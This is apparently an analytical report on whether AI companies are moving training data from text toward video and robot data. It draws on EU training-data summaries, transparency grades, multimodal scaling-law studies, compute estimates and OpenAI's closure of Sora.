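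The OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta filings report nothing in the "Other" row, so these companies disclosed no robot or sensor data for the models in the table. This is weak evidence against a shift towards action data in their main products, though a separate robot model would need its own filing.

### What a million hours of video amounts to

A million hours is about 114 years of continuous viewing, but other parts of the same document suggest that Astra did not learn from all of it as moving images. OpenAI describes the whole corpus as designed for a "text-output model with multimodal understanding capabilities". The document's video row describes the material as "represented in part through transcripts, captions, or metadata". A later box mentions audiovisual content used through captions, transcripts and similar text, without the words "in part".

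The first wording could describe a model that trained on many frames, while the second suggests that the model trained mostly on what people said in the videos. OpenAI also used both wordings for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so its description didn't change when the video band rose.

It makes a large difference which is right. If a model converts video into tokens, the total is:

tokens = hours × 3,600 × tokens per second

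Suppose the model takes in one frame a second and uses 258 tokens for each. This rate is an assumption, and companies choose different ones. Then:

- 1 million hours × 3,600 × 258 ≈ 0.93 trillion tokens
- 10 trillion tokens ÷ (3,600 × 258) ≈ 10.8 million hours

So a company that had just entered the top video band would have less than a tenth as many video tokens as text tokens, even if it used every frame sampled at this rate. It would need nearly 11 million hours of video to match the minimum for the top text band.

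An hour of video frames produces about 77 times as many tokens as an hour of transcript. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says 9,000 words an hour, or roughly 12,000 tokens, so a million hours of transcripts is only 0.012 trillion tokens.

The next table extends the calculation to larger collections, including one where the company uses frames from a tenth of its videos and transcripts from the rest. Amounts are in trillions of tokens.

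| Hours of video | All as frames | One tenth as frames | All as transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 10.8 million | 10.0 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 100 million | 93 | 10.4 | 1.2 |

A company could tick the top video band in any of these nine cases. If it also had 10 trillion tokens of text, video would make up about 0.1% of the combined total in the smallest case and 90% in the largest. More text would lower these percentages, and more frames per second would raise them. A video generator, which has to reproduce smooth motion, would probably need many more frames than a chatbot that answers questions about clips.

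These are shares of tokens, so they don't settle how much training compute went to video or what kind of backbone the model has.

Whether a company reports training on video can depend on whether it counts transcripts as video or text. Anthropic lists speech-to-text models among the sources of its synthetic data, so Claude Opus 5 learned from some transcribed speech. But Anthropic entered "Not applicable" for both audio and video, presumably because the material was already text when training began. This seems the better reading of the template, because its sizes refer to data after pre-processing. If OpenAI's video material consists mostly of transcripts, Astra and Opus 5 may differ less than the boxes ticked in their summaries suggest.

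Google describes the relevant datasets as "containing a sequence of image frames that may be accompanied by audio", which is closer to what most people mean by video. The description still doesn't specify how many frames Gemini trained on. Google left the comments box empty, and OpenAI wrote "N/A" in its own.

A company that ticks the top band has processed a lot of audiovisual material for training, which a purely text-based company would not have done. But ticking it is now common. Suppose, as a guess, that 98% of companies moving away from text would tick the top video band, and that 90% of comparable companies not doing so would tick it too. The likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1, so a tick would raise the estimated probability that a company is shifting from 10% to just under 11%.

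An empty video row would then be more informative than a full one. On the same guesses, 2% of the shifting companies and 10% of the others would fail to reach the top band, so a failure to reach it would lower a 10% estimate that a company is shifting to about 2%. Claude Opus 5 is the clearest case in the table, as long as Anthropic isn't training a separate model on video.

### How the AI Accountability Lab grades the filings

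The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for these summaries and grades them. Its *Methodology* distinguishes transparency from usefulness. A summary is transparent if it gives its information clearly, accurately and consistently, and useful if it lets the people affected understand the training and act on what they learn.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) grades Meta's training-data summary for Muse Spark as a whole, then grades seven parts of it, such as public datasets, web crawling and user data. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards transparency, while accessibility and comprehension count towards usefulness. The summary scored 53.61% for transparency (C) and 48.64% for usefulness (D+). The part on synthetic and other data scored zero for usefulness.

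The general information section, which contains the table of sizes, scored 90.91% for usefulness, even though nobody can work out from it how much video the model was trained on. The lab designed its grades around the needs of rightsholders and others with claims under EU law, so the grades are a poor guide to which filings to trust when tracking the training mix.

By late 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, 64 of them with grades. The small French company Pleias received an A+ for both qualities for its models Baguettotron and Monad. Leading companies did worse:

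| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |

The template asks companies to name the internet domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10% by size, and to represent all types of data. This list would show whether video sites were among a company's main sources. But the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's filing for Astra lists only categories, such as technical repositories and document-hosting services.

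The lab also objects to summaries that cover a whole family of models. Google's single summary covers Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several others. If Google had trained one of the later models on much more video, the summary would not show which one, or when. Anthropic and Mistral file separately for models within a family, which makes changes easier to see.

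Revisions can also go unnoticed. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) grades a version that OpenAI last updated on 26 June 2026. The file is now dated 29 July but is still marked version 1. Anyone who wants to track changes in the bands has to keep dated copies.

The lab's own pages also contain minor errors. Its entry for GPT-5.5 gives GPT-5's release date, and its notes on Muse Spark name a Microsoft model at one point. These errors are a reason to check a band against the company's document before relying on it.

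### The models without a summary

The lab's most important finding for this purpose is a list of 46 models whose summaries it thinks are due but could not find. The list includes the video generators Sora 2, which OpenAI has since closed, and Google's Veo 3.1. It also includes Gemini Omni, Microsoft's robot model VITRA, and four of Google's Gemini Robotics models (1.5, ER 1.5, ER 1.6 and ER 2).

The AI Accountability Lab calls this analysis preliminary, and at least one entry looks doubtful. The analysis lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's summary as missing, but Google names that model in its filing for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab describes the summaries as very hard to locate, so some of the others it lists as missing may exist. A missing summary also doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke the law. Maynard, who found none for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, notes that the duty to publish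 one depends on whether its developer, Moonshot AI, put the model on the EU market.

Summaries are also missing for some language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. These gaps matter little, because providers have filed summaries for similar models. The missing video and robot models are the ones most likely to have been trained mainly on something other than text, so finding no mostly non-text corpus in the available summaries would be much weaker evidence against a shift than it seems.

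In the earlier example, the absence of an indicator lowered a 10% estimate to about 5%. Now suppose that only a quarter of the relevant models have a summary, so the indicator appears in roughly 15% of cases with a shift and 5% without, instead of 60% and 20%. Its absence then lowers the estimate only to about 9%, although its presence would still be as strong evidence of a shift as before.

ByteDance has published summaries for its video generators Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, and Midjourney has published one for its image and video models. So companies can use the template for video models, and the gap comes partly from companies that haven't used it.

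Robot controllers may fall outside the law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the Commission initially assesses whether a model is general-purpose by checking whether its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and whether it can produce text, images, video or audio. A controller that outputs only arm movements would seem to fail the second test. A world-action model that generates video might pass it, while one that predicts compact summaries of each frame might not, so the public record could cover only one of two robots that do the same housework.

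Early text-light agents could also be too small to need a summary, even if they showed that the method worked. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, a model with 0.4 billion parameters, the size of LeWAM, would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP.

### How the template could change

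The Commission has said it may review the template in light of experience and technological change. To make the summaries useful as an indicator, it should ask for each type of data as a share of all the tokens the model trained on, counting repeats. Four bands would be enough: under 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, and over 50%. Video that reached the model only as transcripts or captions should count as text. Robot actions and sensor readings should have their own row rather than falling under "Other".

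Two hypothetical companies each have 20 trillion tokens of text. One adds transcripts from 5 million hours of video, which at the earlier rates is 0.06 trillion tokens, or 0.3% of its total. The other adds frames from 40 million hours of video, which is about 37 trillion tokens, or 65% of its total. Both would tick the same boxes on the present template. If the template had bands for each data type's share of the total, the first company would report under 1% video and the second over 50%.

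Companies would probably object that the mix is a trade secret, and the Commission accepted that argument when it decided not to require exact figures. Broad shares would reveal more than the present bands, but not the sources, the filtering or the exact recipe. Some developers already disclose more than they have to. Bria, an image-generation company, wrote "479 million images" in its summary, and technical reports for some other models give proportions. A harder problem is that companies turn images into tokens in different ways, so the same video could count for more at one company than at another. The template would have to require companies to report the sampling rate and the number of tokens per frame.

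Some models have no summary, and better bands wouldn't fix that. Each filing should therefore list every AI model the company offers in the EU, with the summary that covers it or the reason none is required. Google would then have to account for Veo 3.1 and the Gemini Robotics models, and the AI Office could check its answer. If Google replied that a robot controller doesn't meet the definition of a general-purpose model, outsiders would at least know that the controller existed and that its training data was undisclosed.

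## Reading technical reports and experiments on mixed training data

A company's technical report can give amounts where an EU summary gives only bands, but those amounts can be ambiguous. The headline training figure for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), is about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens. The split could be even, or it could be 14.9 trillion text tokens and 0.1 trillion visual ones. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Kimi K2.5 as an example of adding vision to a finished language model and continuing to train it, so the 15 trillion may cover only the continued training and leave out the text used before it.

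### Getting from a headline figure to a mix

A reader first needs to know whether percentages count samples or tokens. The Apple study *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) drew 45% of its training samples from captioned images, 45% from web documents that mix pictures with text, and 10% from plain text. So 90% of the samples could contain images, but those samples also include text. The paper lists an image-to-text ratio of 1.19 for this mix. If that ratio counts tokens, images made up 54% of the total. Ratios can also be mistaken for shares. The highest setting that Wu and colleagues tried, 0.3 multimodal tokens for every text token, is a multimodal share of 23%, not 30%.

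Action data can be counted as text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models partly on recordings of robots navigating, and wrote each movement as a string of numbers in ordinary text tokens.

Repetition is easy to miss. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained models on the same 5 billion vision tokens up to five times over and compared them with models that saw fresh data. For a model that makes r passes over U unique tokens, they fitted:

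fresh-data equivalent = U × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))]

R measures how slowly a type of data loses value when it is repeated, and was 1.00 for vision and 1.76 for audio. A second pass over vision data is worth 63% as much as the same amount of fresh data, a third pass 23% and a fifth 3%. Five passes over 5 billion vision tokens use as much compute as 25 billion fresh tokens, but by this formula they are worth only about 10 billion.

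Khandelwal and colleagues also used their results to plan a data mix for a 120-billion-parameter model with a training budget of 15 trillion tokens. They assumed the developer had 15 trillion unique text tokens, 1 trillion vision tokens and 0.5 trillion audio tokens, and cared equally about all three. The best plan used 9.7 trillion text tokens once, the vision data 2.6 times and the audio data 5.3 times. A report on such a model could truthfully give the non-text share as about 35% of the tokens trained on, 13% of the unique tokens used or 9% of the unique tokens available.

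| Way of counting (trillions of tokens) | Text | Vision | Audio | Non-text share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | 9.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Tokens processed in training | 9.7 | 2.6 | 2.65 | 35% |
| Fresh-data equivalent | 9.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 24% |

The second row is the right one for compute if every token passes through the same number of parameters. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token applies only to these active parameters. Tong and colleagues trained an MoE model with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. That took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and using the full parameter count would give a figure nine times too high. Many models also have a separate image encoder, which adds compute in proportion to its own parameters times the image tokens it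 processes. If the encoder was trained beforehand, the images used to train it don't appear in the new model's data mix.

A model can learn to predict images or only take them as input. The Apple models take in images but output only text. Each image becomes 256 patches, so with a 20-token caption (an assumed length) the model reads 276 tokens and learns to predict 20 of them. The models of Tong and colleagues also learn to generate images and video frames, as any world model that predicts pictures must. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted image description and image generation separately, adding text to the mix improved their models' descriptions but hindered generation. A report that gives the number of visual tokens without saying which ones the model predicts therefore leaves out a large part of what the model learned to do.

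The result of training depends on the order of the data as well as the mix. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained several models on the same 56 billion tokens, 45% of them from captioned images. One model with a billion parameters saw everything mixed from the start, which the paper calls *early fusion*. Another saw all the text first and then only captioned images. The second model largely lost its language ability. Its perplexity on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where lower is better, was 558, compared with 27 for the first. It became better at predicting captions, but not consistently better on tests of visual understanding. Early fusion also did better in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), where models that got visual data late relied on what they had learned from language.

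### How much companies withhold

Few outsiders can do these calculations for leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how the models are used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Training data and training compute, which these calculations require, were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

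The editions before and after the fall are not fully comparable, because the researchers changed the questions and added companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, for the 2024 edition but not for the next one.

Developers that release a model's weights may not disclose its training data. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release their models' weights, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also had open flagship models, averaged 30, below the average of 36 for the middle group as a whole, which also includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anyone can download an open model and see how many parameters it has and how they connect, which helps check the backbone, but the files don't list the training data.

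The index covers much more than data, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that a company reveals 30% of its mix. Its five indicators on the properties of training data cover size, languages, domains, outside access and whether others could reproduce the dataset. The split between text, images and video is not a separate indicator, so a company could score well without disclosing it.

A company's silence about its training data mix is hardly evidence either way, because most companies say little whether or not they are moving away from text. Published experiments are a better source on the underlying question of whether developers have a reason to move.

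### What images and video do to a model's language

These experiments train many small models on different mixes and fit a formula, called a *scaling law*, that predicts how larger ones would do. The basic form is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out data. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers fit the other terms to their results. Shukor and colleagues fitted this equation to image-and-text models and got values of α and β close to those for language models.

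Khandelwal and colleagues changed N (model size) and D (amount of training data) to allow for competition between types of data. They replaced D with the equivalent amount of fresh data, adjusted up or down for the other data in the mix, and reduced N to account for the part of the model taken up by that other data. Liew and colleagues instead added a term for the disruption when a model trained on text starts training on images. Wu and colleagues fitted loss directly as a function of compute.

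| Study | Model sizes | Non-text data in the main mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters | 60% to 90% captioned images and mixed documents |
| Tong and colleagues | 2.3 billion parameters (1.5 billion active) by default, plus MoE models of 13.5 billion and more | 520 billion text tokens, with or without 520 billion of video, captioned images and robot navigation |
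| Wu and colleagues | 71 million to 3 billion active parameters | 250 billion text tokens plus 0 to 75 billion multimodal |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters | 5% to 50% vision when mixed with text alone |
| Liew and colleagues | 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters | 45% captioned images in the timing test |

Adding visual data reduced language ability surprisingly little. When Tong and colleagues added video to a fixed amount of text, the model predicted ordinary web text slightly better than one trained on the text alone. Adding captioned images made predictions slightly worse, probably because captions are an odd kind of writing. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every model trained on a mix did a little worse than the text-only model. Wu and colleagues found about the same average score on 16 text benchmarks, including coding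 and mathematics, however much visual data they added.

Both results come from holding the amount of text constant, so the mixed models had more training in total. A company with a fixed budget would have to cut something else to add that training. Wu and colleagues estimate that matching a text-only model's loss takes 4.7% more compute when there is one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9% more when there are three. Khandelwal and colleagues found more direct interference. Adding 100 billion vision tokens to 1 trillion text tokens cancelled the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens.

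The two studies may disagree because they used different data and model designs. Khandelwal's vision data consisted of image-caption pairs, while Tong's best result came from video without captions, in a model with separate parameters for text and images in part of each layer. Either way, the penalty is small enough that a company could accept it, though it is less clear what the company would get in return.

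### Perception, reasoning and agents

Most of the gains from mixed training data are in perception. Models trained on images are better at answering questions about images, which is useful but gives a company no reason to replace its language backbone.

The best evidence that training on visual data carries over to reasoning in text comes from questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models trained with visual data answered these questions better than models trained on text alone. The difference was marginal in the smallest models and grew with model size up to 3 billion active parameters, the largest size tested. But the average score across the text benchmarks stayed flat, so there is no sign of a similar gain in reasoning generally.

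Tong and colleagues tested an agent task that involved planning in a learned model. The system received four camera frames and a picture of a goal. It proposed 120 sequences of eight movements, predicted where each would lead, and refined them towards the one whose final frame looked most like the goal. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation recordings and 50 billion of general video planned more accurate routes than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation recordings alone. In a further test with a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once navigation recordings made up about 1% of the training data.

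This finding matters more for a shift away from text than the results on answering questions about images. Robot recordings are scarce and video is plentiful, so if models can learn most of what they need from general video, one obstacle to text-light agents becomes much smaller. Still, moving a camera towards a picture is a narrow task. The experiment did not show that such a model could plan a long job in a kitchen or beat an agent with a language backbone at any task. Ordinary text also helped the navigation model, though less than video did, so the result doesn't support leaving text out.

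### Does the best share rise with scale?

Suppose that small models do best with 10% visual data and large ones with 50%. Companies would then have a reason to change their mix as their models grew, even if nobody had planned a move away from text. Tong and colleagues report a result of this kind. They trained models of several sizes at each of several compute budgets and found the size and number of tokens that gave the lowest loss, separately for text and for images. With compute C, the best number of tokens grew as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision, while the best model size grew as C^0.47 and C^0.37. Tokens therefore grow with model size N as follows:

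- language: N^(0.53/0.47) = N^1.13
- vision: N^(0.63/0.37) = N^1.70

The ratio of vision to language data grows as about N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. A model with 100 times as many parameters would need 14 times as much vision data relative to text, and one with 1,000 times as many would need 51 times as much. The token exponents for the MoE models were closer together, at 0.59 and 0.64, which reduces these increases to about 5 and 10 times.

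If the best mix at 1 billion parameters were 10% vision (an invented starting point), the shares would grow like this:

| Parameters | Ordinary model | MoE model (active parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10% | 10% |
| 100 billion | 61% | 35% |
| 1 trillion | 85% | 54% |

The other studies don't support such a steep rise. Their exponents give the following changes in the ratio of visual to text data when a model grows a hundredfold.

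| Study | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary models | 14 times |
| Tong and colleagues, MoE models | About 5 times |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.7 to 1.4 times, depending on the mix |
| Shukor and colleagues, captioned images | About 1.05 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | About 1 time |

Tong's models had to generate images while Apple's only had to describe them, which may explain part of the difference but not all of it, because Khandelwal's models generated images too. The two sets of exponents also aren't strictly comparable, because Khandelwal and colleagues counted all the parameters of their MoE models, while Tong and colleagues counted only the active ones. All of the figures extrapolate far beyond the models anyone trained, and a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the prediction over a factor of 100.

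Liew and colleagues found a reason for the share to stay low. Raising the proportion of captioned images improved caption prediction less in larger models, while the damage to text performance did not shrink. Part of the benefit shrank as N^−0.5, where N is model size, so a model 100 times as large gets a tenth of that part.

These results also don't establish a single best share of non-text data, because each exponent describes what is best for predicting one type of data, and a company has to decide how much it cares about each type. The 35% non-text plan above came from giving text, vision and audio equal weight. A company that cared only about text would have chosen almost no vision or audio data. An indicator of the shift should use success at agent tasks as its target, but none of these studies measures how the best share for those tasks changes with model size. As of late 2026, this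 indicator has one positive reading, for predicting images, and several that are close to flat.

### Why the experiments come first

Before a large training run, developers use small runs to choose the data mix, because large runs are too expensive to repeat. The experiments by Khandelwal and colleagues took roughly 300,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA GH200s, so a company with 1,000 of those chips could finish them in less than two weeks. Collecting the data and then training, adjusting and testing the large model might take another year. An outsider who reads the experiments could therefore see the reason for the choice about a year before learning of it from the product or the EU filing that accompanies it.

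Companies can keep their own experiments private, and leading ones probably run better versions of these. But staff from Apple, Meta and Tencent took part in three of the public studies. Liew and colleagues did their study under a Japanese government programme to build a multimodal model for robots, so people who want to build agents are already interested in the question.

Convincing evidence would need models of at least three sizes, several data mixes at each size trained with the same total compute, and a test that requires an agent to complete a task. The share of non-text data that works best would have to rise with model size, and a second group would have to replicate the result with different data. A single positive paper deserves as little weight as the early papers on reasoning did.

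Even a confirmed rise would show only that the training-data mix was likely to change. All the models in these studies learned from both text and images, and a company could follow the steepest curve to 85% vision data while its agents still wrote their plans in English.

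## Estimating how much compute and money goes to video and robotics

An experiment can give a company a reason to change its training mix, and its spending would show whether it has done so. But no frontier laboratory publishes how it divides its compute among text, images, video and robot data. Anthropic disclosed more than most when it filed a prospectus to sell shares in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, all of the company's work draws on one pool of chips, and Anthropic has not explained how it divides that pool among training, research and customers, let alone among types of data. Outsiders can still put rough limits on the share going to video and robotics by adding up what they know about individual training runs.

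### Final runs, experiments and serving

A company's compute bill covers different kinds of work. The *final training run* produces the model the company releases. Experiments come before that run and include small test runs, synthetic data generation and models that are never released. *Serving*, also called inference, means running the finished model for users.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Denain and Wu found similar patterns at two smaller Chinese companies, where final runs made up 12.3% of research and development compute at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

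The division matters particularly for video, because a video product can use a lot of serving compute after a modest training run. A chatbot's answer may be a few hundred tokens long, while a video generator has to produce every frame, and Activant Capital, an investment firm, notes that the costs of the dominant method rise steeply with the length of the clip. An observer can infer from a large bill for serving video that people are making clips, but can infer almost nothing about how the company builds its agents. An early attempt to build an agent on a video backbone would fall under experiments, the part of the bill that outsiders know least about.

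### The largest known runs

Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which had 33 entries around mid-2025. It later published a training compute figure for Grok 4, a language model from xAI, which it called the largest known.

| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Language | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Not given |
| Grok-3 | Language | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision |
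| Claude Opus 4 | Language | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | Language | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 | Video | Over 10²⁵, no figure | Speculative |
| Meta Movie Gen | Video | Slightly under 10²⁵ | Reported figure |

The compute estimates for the video entries are weak. Epoch AI put Sora and Google's Veo models above the compute threshold because people preferred their output to Movie Gen's and because OpenAI and Google had more chips than Meta. This reasoning fails if OpenAI or Google found a more efficient method. Estimates for language models are better but still rough. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores for models whose compute it already knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

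Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in the same year as Movie Gen, was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times as much compute as Movie Gen. These were Meta's largest known language and video runs of that year. Grok 4 used 50 times as much compute as Movie Gen, but that comparison is less fair because the two models came out about nine months apart, and compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year.

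The list contains no robot models, so an observer has to estimate their compute from parameters and tokens, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. For a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, the size of DreamZero, a low estimate would be based on one pass over 20,000 hours of video at 258 tokens a second, the rate assumed earlier for EU filings. A high estimate would be based on a million hours at ten times that rate.

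- Low: 6 × 14 billion × 0.019 trillion tokens ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP
- High: 6 × 14 billion × 9.3 trillion tokens ≈ 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Even the high estimate is less than 1/600 of Grok 4's compute, though it excludes pretraining the video backbone, which belongs with the video runs. The low estimate is small enough that a university could afford the run. Robotics compute could therefore still be far too small to notice when a robotics company shows that a text-light agent works.

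### A worked example: OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's models from 2024 and early 2025 are the best example for estimating how much of the compute for a company's final training runs went to video, because Epoch AI has published a compute range for each one. Video in this period means Sora Turbo, the version of its video generator that OpenAI released in December 2024.

Epoch AI gives most of its ranges in FLOP but estimates GPT-4.5 from the number of chips and the length of the run. To compare them, both have to be in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Denain and Wu's formula does this and then converts the result to money:

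GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

An NVIDIA H100 chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Denain and Wu put utilisation, the fraction of that peak a training run achieves, at 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 23%, roughly the middle of that range, one chip performs about 8.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour.

Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4.5 is 40,000 chips for 90 days, or 86 million GPU-hours. Its high estimate is 100,000 chips for 165 days, or 396 million GPU-hours. The table converts the other models at 23% utilisation, and its middle column is the geometric mean of the low and high inputs.

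| Millions of GPU-hours | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora Turbo | 1.2 | 12 | 122 |
| GPT-4.5 | 86 | 185 | 396 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 27 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.2 | 3.9 | 12 |
| Reasoning models and updates to GPT-4o | 0.3 | 4.4 | 83 |

The lowest possible share for video on these figures combines the low value for Sora Turbo with the high values for everything else:

1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 396 + 61 + 12 + 83) ≈ 0.2%

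The highest does the opposite:

122 ÷ (122 + 86 + 12 + 1.2 + 0.3) ≈ 55%

The middle column gives about 5%. Its total of 233 million GPU-hours would cost $466 million at $2 an hour, close to Denain and Wu's figure of about $500 million.

Either extreme would require several unlikely errors at once. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives an 80% range of about 0.5% to 40%. Nearly all of that width comes from Sora Turbo, whose high estimate is 100 times its low one, so better information about GPT-4.5 would hardly narrow the range, but it would shift the middle estimate. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of what the chip count implies at 23% utilisation. Using Epoch's figure raises the middle estimate of video's share to about 10%.

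Video's share of all research and development is even harder to estimate. Sora Turbo's final run would have cost between $2.4 million and $244 million, or 0.05% to 5% of the $5 billion. If video used the same proportion of experiments as of final runs, the middle estimate of its share would stay at 5%, but OpenAI may not divide its experiments that way. The calculation would also leave out any large video project that never led to a release.

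A range this wide can't show a gradual change. If OpenAI's video share doubled from 5% to 10%, both figures would be well inside the range. The method could only detect a very large shift, such as a video run with several times the compute of the company's largest language run.

OpenAI also has so much compute now that a major video project need not take a large share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the company's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that, running for a year at 23% utilisation, would provide about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the high estimate for Sora Turbo.

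A company may put a large share of its training compute into video because video brings in a large share of its revenue. Denain and Wu estimate that a single video model, Hailuo 02, took about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, roughly in line with the 32.7% of revenue that the Hailuo products brought in that year.

### How OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and launched a social app for AI-generated video in autumn 2025. The app reached first place in Apple's App Store and then fell to 165th, according to reporting by the technology news site The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning to integrate its video AI Sora into ChatGPT*. In December 2025, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license some of its characters for use in Sora.

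On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app and the service that let other companies build on the model. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and 24 September for the service. Disney withdrew from the deal. In The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, blames "a lack of compute" and says the decision is "not a 'never'". In an internal memo, OpenAI also ruled out putting Sora into ChatGPT because it needed the compute for its main priorities.

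Reports of the Sora app's cost differ by a factor of 15. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a cost of about $1 million a day and a fall in users from about a million to 500,000. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) gives a cost of $15 million a day and total revenue of $1.4 million.

The lower figure, $1 million a day, fits better with OpenAI's compute spending. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and serving took about half of its compute in 2025. That puts serving in 2025 at around $8 billion. An app costing $1 million a day would use about 4% of that over a year. At $15 million a day, it would use about two-thirds, leaving about a third for ChatGPT and its roughly one billion users. The higher figure might be the daily cost during a brief peak, but it can't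 be the cost of a normal day.

Even at $1 million a day, serving the app for a month would cost more than the middle estimate of $24 million for training Sora Turbo. The app ran on a later model, Sora 2, which probably cost more to train, but treating the app's total cost as spending on video training would still have led to a large overestimate.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI moved the compute to coding, business products and agents. OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models, which is better evidence about training than the closure of the app.

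OpenAI told Axios that Sora's researchers would continue "to focus on world simulation research to advance robotics" (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Bill Peebles, who led Sora, left in April. In his farewell message, quoted in Bug's *Voditelj Sore napušta OpenAI*, he thanked colleagues for letting the team explore ideas away from the company's main direction. The remaining Sora researchers joined Aditya Ramesh's world-simulation programme, from which OpenAI's robotics team had grown.

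In November 2026, OpenAI disbanded that robotics team too. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, a Fortune exclusive, that the researchers moved to the main research group and the hardware staff to the group that builds products. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company's researchers had expected at the start of the year to make the most progress in robotics by building on models such as Sora, but then found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. OpenAI still plans a humanoid robot, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is aiming for a first public demonstration in 2027.

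The video model itself may continue outside OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) summarises a report from October that OpenAI was in talks to give Sora to a start-up co-founded by Peebles that makes AI video for film-makers.

### Against a product, or against the shift?

The March closure is evidence mainly against the product. The app was unpopular and used scarce chips, so OpenAI had reason to close it whether or not it expected future agents to learn from video. OpenAI also kept the researchers on world simulation, which suggests it still considered video useful for robots. The cancelled training runs are mild evidence against a shift in compute away from text.

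OpenAI considered building robot controllers from video models but, by its own account, decided in November to use general models that also write text and code. This is the clearest public case of a leading company weighing both approaches and rejecting the one that could lead to agents that rely little on text.

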